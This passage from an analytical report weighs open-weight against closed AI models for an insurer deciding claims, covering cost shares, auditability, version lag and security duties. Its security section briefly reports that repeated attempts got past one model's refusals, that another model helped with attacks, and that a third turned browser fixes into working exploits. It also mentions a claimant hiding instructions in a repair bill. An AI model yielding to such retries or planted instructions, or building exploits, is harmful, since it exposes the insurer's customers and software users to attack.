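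The insurer could then weigh those errors against the value of being able to replay and inspect decisions. It could also divide the work as AT&T does, keeping routine claims on its own model and sending difficult ones to a hosted model. But householders are probably most likely to dispute the difficult claims, and the insurer would be unable to replay the decisions on those.

### What adoption figures count

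Open-weight models have spread quickly among software developers. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway that passes requests to many models. Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. On OpenRouter, their share of use by Americans rose from 10% to 58% in a year.

These customers are unlikely to be typical. People use a gateway to compare or switch models, while a company with a large contract with OpenAI or Anthropic may call those models directly and so not appear in the figures.

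A share of tokens can also be much larger than a share of spending. If open-weight models supply a fraction $x$ of the tokens at a fraction $p$ of the closed price, their share of spending is

$$\frac{xp}{xp + 1 - x}$$

Tang says some open models cost as little as 20% of the closed price. At that ratio, open models with 56% of tokens would account for only 20% of spending. AISI estimated the cost of one simulated attack at $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If these ratios held across Vercel's traffic, open models' share of spending would be about 41% at GLM's ratio and 2% at DeepSeek's.

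Neither figure measures operator control. A customer who reaches an open-weight model through Vercel or OpenRouter is using a hosted model. AT&T can run open models in its own data centres but expects to use cloud services as well, so its 40% doesn't measure how much it hosts itself.

### Reasons for choosing open weights

Price is the main reason companies give in these reports. AT&T also wants to avoid becoming "beholden to any one solution". Banks can keep customer recordings in-house by transcribing them with an open model. The industry body that promotes OTel mentions "maintaining control", but it means choosing where the model runs.

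None of the companies gives auditability as its reason. AISI mentions safety research that requires the weights, including its own, but it is a government research institute, not a typical customer. A few press interviews can't show how often auditability matters in private, especially when the articles are about cost. Still, a company that switched to save money may not have kept the records needed for an audit.

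### Security work for the operator

A company that hosts its own model takes over work that a closed developer would have done. AISI points out that a developer can monitor requests, block users and improve its filters only while it controls access. Once the weights are public, the developer can't do any of this for copies that others run.

An operator can add its own filters and monitoring, and it probably should. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's security tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks in the joint British and American test. These results are evidence against relying on a model's built-in safeguards, although an insurer is less concerned with attacks on browsers than with a claimant who hides instructions in a repair bill.

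The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing security risks covers certain closed models but apparently not open-weight ones. A customer of a closed model might therefore benefit from an outside review that nobody has done for the open model it could download instead.

The serving software also needs security fixes. Publishing a fix for open-source software can reveal the flaw to attackers before users install the fix. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Model-serving software can have the same problem, so an insurer that uses it would need staff ready to install fixes quickly. Each fix changes the served system, so an insurer that wants exact replay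 must also keep the old version on an isolated machine.

### Withdrawal and fixed versions

Self-hosting protects a customer from losing the model. AISI calls open-weight models "a dependable base that providers can’t change or deprecate". Customers of Anthropic's own service couldn't keep Claude 3 Haiku after Anthropic retired it there, but Moonshot can't remove Kimi K3.1 Pro from an insurer's disks.

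The developer still has some influence. Some licences restrict commercial use, so an insurer needs one that covers deciding claims for as long as it has to be able to rerun them. The developer could also stop publishing weights, which would leave the insurer with a working model that fell further behind newer models each month.

Any customer that keeps one version gives up some capability over time. If a model is $L$ months behind when the customer installs it and the customer replaces it every $U$ months, the average lag is

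$$L + \frac{U}{2}$$

provided each replacement is also $L$ months behind. An insurer that installs an open-weight model three months behind and changes it once a year is nine months behind on average. If it named a version of the best hosted model and kept it for a year, it would be six months behind. In this example, keeping the version fixed costs more capability than choosing open weights.

The insurer could reduce the lag by updating more often, but it would then have to test more versions and store them all. It can replay old claims on the old versions, so keeping long records doesn't prevent it from using a newer model for new claims.

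### Closed models on the customer's machines

A closed model that runs on the customer's own machines could avoid the open-weight lag. If the vendor supplied its newest model, $L$ would be close to zero. But vendors decide which models to supply in this form, and a year-old model would be further behind than the best open-weight model.

The customer generally can't inspect the weights unless the vendor agrees. Owning the machine doesn't guarantee access, because the vendor can encrypt the weights and have the package decrypt them only inside a secure enclave, where the customer can't read them.

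This arrangement suits an organisation that worries mainly about silent changes and sudden withdrawal. The customer would still depend on the licence, because a package that needs regular permission from the vendor could stop working when the contract ends.

A vendor could also add a tool for reading activations without releasing the weights, as in Pour Demain's trial. Before it signs, the insurer should ask for this tool, raw-text input, and the right to run old versions for as long as customers can complain.

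Some suppliers offer open models to companies that want outside help running them. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two American companies whose models customers can run on their own servers. Reflection launched with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. An insurer that bought support this way could inspect the weights, but would have to check that its supplier didn't update the serving software without notice.
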